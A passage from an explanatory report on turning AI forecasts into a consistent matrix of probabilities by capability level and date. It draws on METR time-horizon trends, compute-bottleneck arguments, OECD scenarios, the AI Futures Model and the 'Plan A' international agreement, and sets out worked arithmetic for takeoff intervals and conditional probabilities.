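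The gap between a system's first use inside the company that developed it and its release can be short. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, dates Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview to 24 February 2026 and the model's release to 7 April, six weeks later. The gap could be much longer for a system that the law restricts or that its developer prefers to keep secret.

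A capability can be available at a high cost years before it becomes cheap. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that letting a model think 100,000 times longer can bring some abilities forward by about two years. An answer that will cost $1 in 2028 might then be available in 2026 for $100,000. The remote-work threshold set out earlier caps the cost at a professional's pay, so the $100,000 answer wouldn't meet it.

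The longest gap may be the one before social effects. American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before it raised productivity across the sector. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI, because software spreads almost instantly and capable AI might help with its own deployment. They also note that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but this is weaker evidence because opening an account is far easier than reorganising a factory.

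These events needn't happen in the order shown. An unreleased system could cause serious damage in a cyberattack long before employers use it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want capability to guide security measures, while labour and education policy can follow the economic effects.

An arrival date in the matrix is the date a system first passes the threshold, so expected lags can go in a note beside each row. Outsiders may not learn of a laboratory success until months later, so the record should also include the date the evidence became public.

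### Calendar years, years from now or computing power

Calendar years suit most plans because budgets, elections and laws have calendar dates. "Years from now" shows how much time is left, but the date it refers to moves as time passes, as it did in Korinek's scenarios. Measuring in years from now can also hide a bad forecasting record. Sarma and colleagues cite evidence, from a small dataset, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. A forecaster who said "in 20 years" in both 1990 and 2010 looks consistent on that scale, even though the predicted date slipped from 2010 to 2030.

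A third option is to measure progress by its inputs, so a column might be labelled "when the largest training run uses 1,000 times today's computing power". This makes sense if computing power, or compute, drives capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what that assumption would mean for METR's time horizon.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and new ideas may get harder to find. The growth rate of efficiency then settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, the result is:

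growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of compute

Here *c* is a constant, which they estimated from OpenAI's record. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

To test part of the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family use the same algorithms. Under the theory, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between models and tests, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each training run used its compute. They don't consider this decisive, since it covers only two families.

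A slowdown delays high levels more than low ones. Suppose the time horizon is one work week at the end of 2026 and doubles every six months, but compute growth halves at the end of 2027:

| Time horizon | Without the slowdown | With the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | End of 2027 | End of 2027 | None |
| 64 weeks | End of 2029 | End of 2031 | 2 years |
| About 20 years | End of 2031 | End of 2035 | 4 years |

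The compute column would not change in any of these rows, because each level still needs the same amount of compute. If investment sped up instead, the calendar dates would be earlier, but the compute column would again stay the same.

If compute stopped growing, the world would stay in its current compute column. Researchers could still improve algorithms on existing chips, though more and more slowly, so AI might reach a few more capability levels within that column. The compute axis would not show whether the stop would last two years or fifty.

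Whitfill and colleagues applied their equation to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. The projected date for completing month-long tasks at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% success the delay was seven years. Those dates already look too late, because by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks of about a week, and a month is only two doublings away. The link between slower compute growth and longer delays could still hold.

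Measuring the timing axis in compute would fail if AI systems became good enough to improve algorithms quickly without more compute, which Whitfill and colleagues call a software-only singularity and explicitly exclude. AI would then reach capability levels with less compute than expected, and the compute columns would be as wrong as the calendar ones.

Compute thresholds appeal to governments because compute is easier to observe than capability. But Sarma and colleagues call them crude because the same amount of compute can produce different capabilities, companies can game a threshold, and compute figures are often secret. One compromise is to use calendar years for the columns and write the assumed growth in compute underneath. If investment changes, the planner then knows which dates to recalculate.

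### AGI by about 2030, or slower progress

It is natural to assume that if AGI doesn't arrive in the next five years, it is about as likely to arrive in the five after that. 80,000 Hours argues against this in an article last updated in October 2026. Its argument has four steps:

1. AI improves mainly because developers use more compute and better algorithms. Training compute has grown more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit go about three times further each year.
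2. This growth can probably continue until at least 2028. The largest technology companies can afford the training runs, and leading AI companies already earn about $100 billion a year between them.
3. Soon afterwards, chips, electricity and researchers will become scarce.
4. By about 2028–2032, therefore, AI will either be good enough to keep its own progress going, by paying for more compute and doing research, or progress will slow.

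The third step depends mostly on chip supply. AI chips already use about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading ones. Once they use most of the rest, growth will depend on new factories, which need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Even at maximum output, ASML might support only 20% more chips each year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, compute will grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year, compared with a factor of three to five recently.

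Electricity and staffing also limit growth. AI chips may use 4% of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40%. Steady progress in algorithms also requires an ever larger research workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and it can't grow tenfold many more times.

80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in both compute and researchers slows dramatically, two years' worth of progress could take five to seven years. The equation from Whitfill and colleagues gives about the same answer. If compute grows threefold a year, it increases 9-fold in two years, and the same increase takes five years at the slower rate. If it grows fivefold a year, it increases 25-fold in two years, which would take seven years at the slower rate.

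Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also predicts a slowdown, but for a different reason. Larger projects take longer to get from planning to finished product, and investors facing uncertain returns will want to see results from one step before paying for the next.

Companies might overcome the bottlenecks, though. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so they could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC invested only $150 billion over five years, which is little compared with the trillions AI might earn. Forecasts of a slowdown also have a poor record. When gains from training ever larger models seemed to be fading in 2024, developers made further progress by training models to reason, and time horizons began to double every four months instead of every seven.

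So a slowdown around 2030 is plausible but far from certain, and it wouldn't make the 2030s safe to ignore. Assuming no major pause, 80,000 Hours puts very roughly 40% on a fast scenario, 30% on a medium one (before 2036) and 30% on everything else, and warns that these figures could easily move by 25 percentage points. If "fast" means by the end of 2029 and "medium" means 2030 to 2035, the chance that AI with transformative effects arrives is about 16% a year at first. If it still hasn't arrived by 2030, the chance falls only to about 11% a year for the next six years.

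The argument also depends on the capability level. The article defines AGI as AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people, which is close to Level 2 of the sample grid. But its extrapolation of AI revenue to $10 trillion by around 2030 is linked to AI that can do most remote work, which is closer to Level 1. Level 1 could easily arrive before the slowdown and Level 2 long after it, so the claim "by 2030 or much later" needs to be checked separately for each row.

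### Where to cut the axis

The bottleneck argument is a good reason to make the early columns narrow and the later ones wide. The sample grid's dates of 2028, 2032 and 2045 fit this argument well, because growth in compute can probably continue until 2028, the bottlenecks should either take effect or be overcome by 2032, and change may be slower after that. Each column gives the cumulative probability up to its date, so a planner can find the chance for a period by subtracting the earlier column from the later one. If Level 1 has a 40% chance by 2028 and 55% by 2032, it has a 15% chance of arriving in 2029–2032.

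The planner's lead times matter as much. The eight-year payroll tax reform described earlier would finish at the end of 2034 if it started in January 2027. In the sample grid, arrivals in 2033 and 2040 both first appear in the 2045 column, but the reform would be ready only for the later one, so the finance ministry should add a column for 2034.

Single-year columns usually imply too much precision, as forecasts of the "automated coder" show. The term means AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one of the 33 parameters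 in AI Futures Project's model, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

By August the project had added a method that depends much less on this parameter. It subtracts 1 from the factor by which AI speeds up programmers and assumes the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up from an automated coder at 20. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A third method, based on revenue, gave a similar date. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs to all three methods.

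Once the columns are set, they should stay put when forecasts change. Otherwise nobody can compare this year's matrix with last year's.

### The "later or never" column

Any matrix that holds probabilities needs a last column for everything beyond its final date. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gives the automated coder a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, so a matrix ending in January 2035 would put the other 20% in that column. The column also shows the chance of very late outcomes, which a median doesn't show. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave a median of mid-2032 but left a one-in-ten chance that the date would fall after 2085 or never come.

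A long delay in reaching a capability level is different from a permanent ceiling below it, which no amount of time or money would overcome. In a delay, AI could still reach the level, but something holds it up, such as a shortage of chips or a lack of investors. Research on how to control Level 3 systems will eventually be useful if Level 3 is merely delayed, but if Level 3 is impossible, the money would be better spent on other problems.

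Evidence can help distinguish a delay from a ceiling. If scarce compute is causing a delay, each extra unit of compute still brings the usual gain, but developers get those units slowly. Near a ceiling, developers keep adding compute and the gains shrink towards nothing. Whitfill and colleagues saw gains level off for their largest models, but the fit improved when they corrected for how efficiently the training used its compute, so this is weak evidence for a ceiling. Even a real ceiling might apply only to current methods. 80,000 Hours thinks most of the obstacles it lists can eventually be overcome, though they could delay AGI into the late 2030s.

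The matrix can have separate columns for "after 2045" and "never" where people have reasons to distinguish them. A forecast of "never" can be proved wrong but not confirmed. Still, asking for a figure for each column shows whether a sceptic doubts that the capability level will ever be reached or only expects it to take longer.

### Conditions, and dates that governments choose

Forecasts often depend on conditions that people leave out when they quote the date. 80,000 Hours assumes no major pause. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement continue, and they set aside the possibility of a long stagnation. The AI Futures Project announced in August 2026 that its forecasts are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowdown. Before that, its forecasters hadn't been consistent about this assumption.

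These conditions can easily fail. 80,000 Hours cites a Metaculus forecast from February 2025 that put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at 25%. An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories, and replacing the supply could take a couple of years. A recession or strict regulation could also delay large training runs.

To get an overall probability, a planner multiplies the chance of each situation by the chance of arrival in that situation, and adds the results. With invented figures for Level 3 by the end of 2032:

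| Situation | Chance of the situation | Chance of Level 3 by 2032 in that situation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No major interruption | 75% | 40% | 30% |
| War or economic crisis | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Governments agree to delay it | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| **Overall** | **100%** | | **32%** |

A hospital manager should plan with the 32% figure because they can't affect any of this, while a head of government deciding whether to seek an agreement should compare 40% with zero.

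AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", shows how much government action could change the date. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which then arrives in 2040. Without the two governments' action, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the scenario's announcement (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that the plan would force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

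Under the agreement, each government tracks nearly all of the other's AI chips and inspects the data centres that hold them. AI development continues under a shared limit, pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and goes further only when researchers can make more capable systems safe.

Plan A is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Kokotajlo discusses it in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report in their summary that the scenario's authors put the chance of it or something similar happening at 5–20%. The scenario is therefore a reason to fill in the matrix twice, once with an agreement and once without, but not to move the forecast for superintelligence to 2040.

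Governments also couldn't delay superintelligence for as long as they like. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, gives several reasons. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse. Each side might hide about 1.5% of its chips, and a secret project using them could reach dangerous capabilities in somewhat more than a decade. Training also gets cheaper, so small secret projects become more dangerous over time. Alexander adds that superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the story only for narrative flow. He says trustworthy AI would be guarding against these risks by then, and people should wait if it needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe.

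The sample grid would hide much of the plan. Expert-level AI in the mid-2030s and superintelligence in 2040 both first appear in the 2045 column, so the grid doesn't show the pause between them. Anyone studying a pause needs a column that ends during it, such as 2037.

### The same arrival date with a different takeoff

Two futures can share an arrival date and still leave very different amounts of time for what comes next:

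| | Level 2 arrives | Level 3 arrives | Takeoff interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |
| Slow takeoff | 2035 | 2045 | 10 years |

A government that waits for Level 2 before writing rules for Level 3 has one year to write them in the first future and ten in the second. It couldn't learn which to expect from better forecasts of the 2035 date.

The AI Futures Project forecasts the two separately for this reason. In its model, the speed of takeoff depends largely on whether AI gets better at choosing experiments faster than good ideas become harder to find. If it does, each improvement can take less time than the last, and superintelligence may follow within months of AI that fully automates AI research. If it doesn't, the acceleration gradually stops and further progress has to wait for more compute. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence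 would follow the automated coder within a year, and 60% within three years.

A takeoff forecast should name both of its endpoints. These are usually AGI and superintelligence, but a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy focuses on an earlier interval, which starts with AI that is below human level but already has a huge impact and ends with human-level AI. Someone who expects that interval to be long might still expect a short one between human-level AI and superintelligence.

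The arrival date and the takeoff interval can also affect each other. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 statement from OpenAI, presents a two-by-two matrix in which AGI arrives soon or far in the future and the takeoff after it is slow or fast. Many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival with a slow takeoff, partly because an early arrival would leave less unused compute for a sudden jump.

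Kokotajlo worries about the same mechanism but supports a delay anyway. If an agreement held for some years and then collapsed, developers might restart with ten or even a hundred times more compute than they would have had without the pause, and takeoff would be faster. Plan A therefore has governments respond to a collapse of the agreement by destroying the data centres built after it began. Without such a safeguard, a planner who moves Level 2 from 2030 to 2040 can't assume that Level 3 will also arrive ten years later.

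## Building a consistent table of probabilities

A matrix with well-defined levels and dates still needs something in its cells, and for many plans the most useful thing is a probability. Write T_L for the arrival date of level L. The cell for level L and date t then holds

P(T_L ≤ t)

which is the probability that level L arrives on or before date t. Here is a full table for three nested levels, with C the highest. The figures are illustrative.

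| | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2032 | By the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level A** | 60% | 80% | 92% |
| **Level B** | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| **Level C** | 8% | 28% | 55% |

The table has to pass two checks:

1. Figures never fall from left to right, because a level that has arrived by 2028 has also arrived by 2032.
2. Figures never rise from top to bottom, because AI that has reached C has also reached B.

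The second check is easier to fail because people tend to think about one level at a time. Someone who reads a persuasive essay on superintelligence might raise C by 2032 to 55% and forget that B by 2032 is still at 50%. They then have to raise B or lower C. If neither change seems right, the levels probably aren't nested, as with the Metaculus bundles, and the rows need rewriting.

A table that passes both checks describes at least one coherent set of beliefs, though those beliefs may still be unreasonable. We can show this by drawing a random number from 0 to 100 and having each level arrive when its row reaches that number. If the number is 40, A arrives by 2028, B between 2029 and 2032, and C between 2033 and 2040. Over many draws, this reproduces every figure in the table, and no level arrives before the one below it.

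### The highest level reached

Planners often want to know how far AI will have got by a certain date. The futures in which level L+1 has arrived are all among those in which L has arrived, so the chance that L is the highest level reached by t is

P(T_L ≤ t) − P(T_(L+1) ≤ t)

For the top level there is nothing to subtract, and the chance that AI has reached none of the levels is 100% minus the figure for A. The table above gives these slices:

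| Highest level reached | End of 2028 | End of 2032 | End of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| A only | 35% | 30% | 17% |
| B | 17% | 22% | 20% |
| C | 8% | 28% | 55% |

"A only" is the most likely state in 2032, but a department that planned for it alone would have a 70% chance of being unprepared, including a 50% chance that AI had advanced beyond that level.

Subtraction also makes errors proportionally larger. If the figure for B by 2032 should have been 45% instead of 50%, "A only" rises from 30% to 35% and B falls from 22% to 17%, a loss of almost a quarter of its value. Small differences within a slice therefore deserve little weight.

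### What the table leaves open

The table gives a 25% chance of B by the end of 2028 and a 28% chance of C by the end of 2032. It doesn't give the chance of both, which is needed to calculate how likely C is by the end of 2032 if B arrives by the end of 2028.

Of the futures in which B arrives by 2028, between 32% and 100% also have C by 2032. The maximum is 100% because C by 2032, at 28%, is likely enough to cover all 25 points of B by 2028. The minimum comes from the 8% of futures in which C arrives by 2028, since B must have arrived by then too. The other 20 points of "C by 2032" could all belong to futures in which B arrives between 2029 and 2032, which total 25 points, so the minimum is 8 ÷ 25, or 32%.

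For any two dates, s and a later date t, the chance of C by t given B by s lies between these limits:

- lowest: the larger of P(T_C ≤ s) and P(T_C ≤ t) − [P(T_B ≤ t) − P(T_B ≤ s)], divided by P(T_B ≤ s)
- highest: the smaller of P(T_B ≤ s) and P(T_C ≤ t), divided by P(T_B ≤ s)

Two hypothetical forecasters, Carla and Dev, agree on every figure in the original table but sit at opposite limits. The next table shows how likely each thinks each pair of arrival dates is, in per cent, with Carla's figure first:

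| | C by 2028 | C in 2029–32 | C in 2033–40 | C later or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B by 2028** | 8 / 8 | 17 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 15 | 25 |
| **B in 2029–32** | impossible | 3 / 20 | 22 / 0 | 0 / 5 | 25 |
| **B in 2033–40** | impossible | impossible | 5 / 25 | 20 / 0 | 25 |
| **B later or never** | impossible | impossible | impossible | 25 / 25 | 25 |
| **Total** | 8 | 20 | 27 | 45 | 100 |

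Carla thinks progress is either fast throughout or slow throughout. Dev thinks whatever method produces B will either lead almost directly to C or stop yielding progress. If B arrives in 2030, Carla gives C a 12% chance of arriving by the end of 2032 and Dev gives it 80%. Neither figure appears in the original table.

Subtracting medians doesn't give the takeoff interval. For both Carla and Dev, the probability of B reaches 50% at the end of 2032 and that of C a little before the end of 2040, so the medians are almost eight years apart. The interval needs its own question: "If B arrives by the end of 2028, how likely is C by the end of 2032?" An answer of 20% would be below the minimum the table allows, so either that answer or a figure in the table would have to change.

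Level and timing are separate questions, but they aren't statistically independent. The chance that AI is at exactly level A depends on the date, and an early B makes an early C more likely. Multiplying probabilities as if they were independent can therefore give impossible results. B by 2028 has a probability of 25% and C by 2032 has 28%, so multiplying them gives a 7% chance of both. But C by 2028 guarantees both and has a probability of 8%, so the chance of both must be at least 8%.

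The link between the axes also rules out some combinations. Six of the sixteen cells in Carla and Dev's table are impossible because C can't arrive before B. Some whole histories are impossible too. If the highest level reached at each of three dates can be none, A, B or C, there are 64 conceivable sequences. But the highest level reached never falls, because an arrival date records when a level was first reached, and even a later ban can't undo that. This leaves 20 possible sequences, and a team writing scenarios should pick from those.

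### Turning a trend into a date

The figures have to come from somewhere, and a measured trend is one source. If a level is a time horizon, and that horizon doubles at a steady pace, then

doublings needed = log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

and multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A work month is about 167 hours, so reaching it takes log₂(167 ÷ 12), or 3.8 doublings. At four months each, that is 15 months, which gives May 2027. At seven months each, it is 27 months, or May 2028.

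METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, moves the starting point to about a 40-hour work week, which is 2.1 doublings short of a work month. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. At that pace, the time horizon would reach a work month in seven or eight months, in mid-2027. At the old doubling time of seven months, it would take 14 months, until early 2028.

An error in the current horizon shifts the date by a fixed number of months. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, put a horizon of one work month 1.3 to 5 doublings away, or 5 to 20 months at four months per doubling. Part of the problem was a lack of human data, since METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty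 included. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the latest pace.

An error in the doubling time matters more because it grows with the number of doublings. Two doublings take 7 months at the latest pace and 14 months at the old one, while twenty take 6 years at the latest pace and almost 12 at the old one. ErnestScribbler's recalculation is reassuring because it changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. But it couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the trend itself wrong.

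The choice of period matters more. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, put growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a large share of developers' computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. That slowdown had not appeared on METR's tasks by November 2026.

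METR fits an exponential because it matched the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. But a logistic curve, which levels off, looks like an exponential at first. Until growth visibly slows, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. So the trend contains almost no information about where it will stop, which is what we need to fill in the "later or never" column.

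A planner can turn these doubts into cells by giving each possible pace a probability. Take the row "a work month at 50% success", starting from 40 hours in November 2026, with invented weights:

| Pace from now on | Probability | Level arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 60% | Mid-2027 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 25% | Early 2028 |
| A stall before a work month | 15% | Later or never |

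The row then has probabilities of 60% by the end of 2027 and 85% by the end of 2028. Requiring 80% success would add 2 to 2.6 doublings, because 80% horizons are four to six times shorter. At one doubling every four months, that is a delay of eight to ten months.

### The OECD's rules for four futures

Hobbs and colleagues used the same arithmetic to make the OECD's four scenarios concrete, applying a different rule to the trend in task length for each one. The middle column below gives the rule, and the last column shows the result for software tasks, starting from GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025 and assuming a doubling time of seven months.

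| Scenario | Rule | Software horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4.6 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 40 to 65 hours, depending on when the slowing starts |
| Progress Continues | The doubling time stays the same | About 730 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Far above 730 hours |

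The OECD stops its projections at one month because it considers the time horizon no longer a useful indicator beyond that. It counts every hour of a calendar month, day and night, for a total of 43,830 minutes, or 730 hours. METR's task lengths count only working time, so the OECD's "one month" is more than four work months. Reading it as a 167-hour work month would date that milestone two doublings too late, an error of 15 months at the OECD's pace.

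Hobbs and colleagues ran the exercise for seven kinds of task, using data from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The last column of this table extrapolates each trend from mid-2025 to the OECD's one-month time horizon.

| Kind of task | Longest task at 50% success, in minutes | Doubling time, in months | Reaches 43,830 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 | 2.5 | 2026 |
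| Mathematics questions | 119 | 2.9 | 2027 |
| Software engineering | 137 | 7 | 2030 |
| Using a computer | 1.8 | 4 | 2030 |
| Navigating the web | 2.5 | 5 | 2031 |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 | 6 | 2032 |
| Driving | 93 | 20 | 2040 |

The domains' starting points differ by a factor of 400, but a domain that starts ahead doesn't always arrive first. Driving started far ahead of computer use but arrives ten years later because it improves slowly. METR warns that much of this data is less robust than its software results, so the individual years are not very reliable. But the spread is a good reason not to date a row like "most remote work" from the software results alone.

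The acceleration rule is the weakest part. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *r*, then *n* doublings take

*d* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ] ÷ *r*

With *d* = 7 and *r* = 0.1, the total can never exceed 70 months, however many doublings there are, so the projected horizon becomes infinite in less than six years. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and show that the scenario would come about in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster, in 2034 if it were 3% faster, and by 2037 with no acceleration. At seven months per doubling, 2037 is about twenty doublings after GPT-5, but the OECD's own cut-off is only eight doublings after it. The OECD's dates for Progress Accelerates therefore rely on a part of the curve where, by its own account, the measure no longer works.

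### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project goes further and gives probabilities. Its model tracks "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. It estimates how much effective compute each milestone needs and how quickly developers will reach that amount, allowing for AI that speeds up AI research. Each forecaster gives a range for every uncertain input, and the model uses those ranges to produce many simulated histories, each with dates for all the milestones. As long as the milestones come in order, the resulting table automatically passes both checks, and the takeoff interval can be calculated from the same dates.

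The first major milestone is the Automated Coder, which the original model assumed would require a certain time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this had huge weaknesses, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the milestone or whether any finite one does. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo had by April cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, which at Kokotajlo's pace of four months per doubling brings the date forward by six months without any new trend data.

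So in August they added the two other methods described earlier, based on revenue and on coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers). The milestone's definition specifies the final uplift more precisely than the time horizon, but the present uplift is disputed. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at 4 times, but employees of an AI company may well overestimate it. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 times is between these two estimates.

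Combining the methods gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Such a forecast gives dates for fixed probabilities, so using it in a matrix means converting it to probabilities for fixed dates. For the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's probability must lie between 50% and 90%, Lifland's between 10% and 50%, and Halstead's just under 50%. The three barely differ on the earliest plausible date, but their 90% dates are forty years apart, which a table of medians would not show.

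The forecasts changed sharply in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From its estimate that progress there had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher, AI that can replace a company's research staff, in several ways:

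| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Model, keeping only simulated histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up by now | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per point of a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

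All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work (close to Level 2 of the sample grid) will arrive before 2028.

The second check applies here. If AI that can replace a company's researchers can also replace its programmers, the Automated Coder can't arrive later than the Superhuman AI Researcher. Anyone who now gives the researcher a more than 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 must give the coder at least the same chance of arriving by then. Lifland's August median of January 2030 for the coder is therefore out of date, even without a new forecast for it.

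The February 2027 figure may be the least reliable in the list, although it looks the most sophisticated. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The figure keeps only the histories that match the speed-up, so it relies on a small, unusual subset of the results from a model that has just forecast poorly. Lifland and colleagues recognise this problem and look for what the model got wrong, but reach no firm conclusion.

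### Objections to extrapolation

Critics of these forecasts mostly accept that the measured trends are real but doubt that they measure the right thing. Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google is the most serious version of this objection, because the gap between the trend and real-world horizons isn't constant. By Naam's reconstruction, METR's trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, which puts real-world horizons at roughly 12 and 9 minutes. Between June and October, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the trend predicted.

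If performance on real work lagged by a fixed factor, a planner could add the same delay to every date. Even a 33-fold gap, Naam's figure when comparing the same models, is only about five doublings, or a year and a half at the latest pace. If performance on real work also improves more slowly, the delay grows with each capability level, so adding a fixed delay would not be enough.

Naam lists several replies from other people. One is that the general capability index behind the reconstruction may be the wrong measure. Another is that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead of the other two. A third is that some of the tasks may be impossible, which would lower the 80% horizon of even a perfect model. Impossible tasks could explain a low figure, but they would less easily explain slow growth unless employees also set harder tasks as the models improved.

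The reason for the gap is fairly clear. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which are also easy to put in a benchmark. Choosing a research direction is poorly suited to both. There are still signs of progress. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations for METR, a task on which every model was clearly below the bar a year earlier. METR has too few such tasks to fit a trend.

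The November forecasts avoid part of this objection because they start from the speed of research inside a company instead of from benchmark tasks. But outsiders can't inspect most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anyone can read the staff survey numbers, but nobody can tell how far employees exaggerate.

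A strong argument for extrapolation is that the usual alternative is intuition. Todd and Cotra each checked their own trend-based forecasts for the end of 2026 and found them too slow. This doesn't guarantee that such forecasts will hold up over the next few years, but it counts against dismissing extrapolation as a habit of enthusiasts. A trend is best used to set the middle of a row for a narrow, measurable level. The further a level is from the tasks behind the trend, the more widely the row should spread its probability. For "most remote work", Naam's data justify putting substantial probability on dates years later than METR's curve suggests.

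### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Hobbs and colleagues decline to give probabilities because the future of AI is too uncertain and the experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own ability to predict it. In their view, a figure like 30% would make a guess look more precise than it is, and officials would prepare for the most likely scenario and forget the others.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about a race to superintelligence. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, and the team published numerical forecasts alongside it. Even so, many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

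The most likely year for AGI can be earlier than the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and less in each year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 before publication, and that the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians as late as the early 2030s. The post suggests thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

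This episode is the best argument for publishing probabilities. Readers will assign them to scenarios whether or not any are published, and they'll often choose badly. Someone given the OECD's four scenarios without figures can easily treat them as equally likely, at 25% each, though nobody at the OECD made that judgement. A table can also express low confidence by spreading the probability widely.

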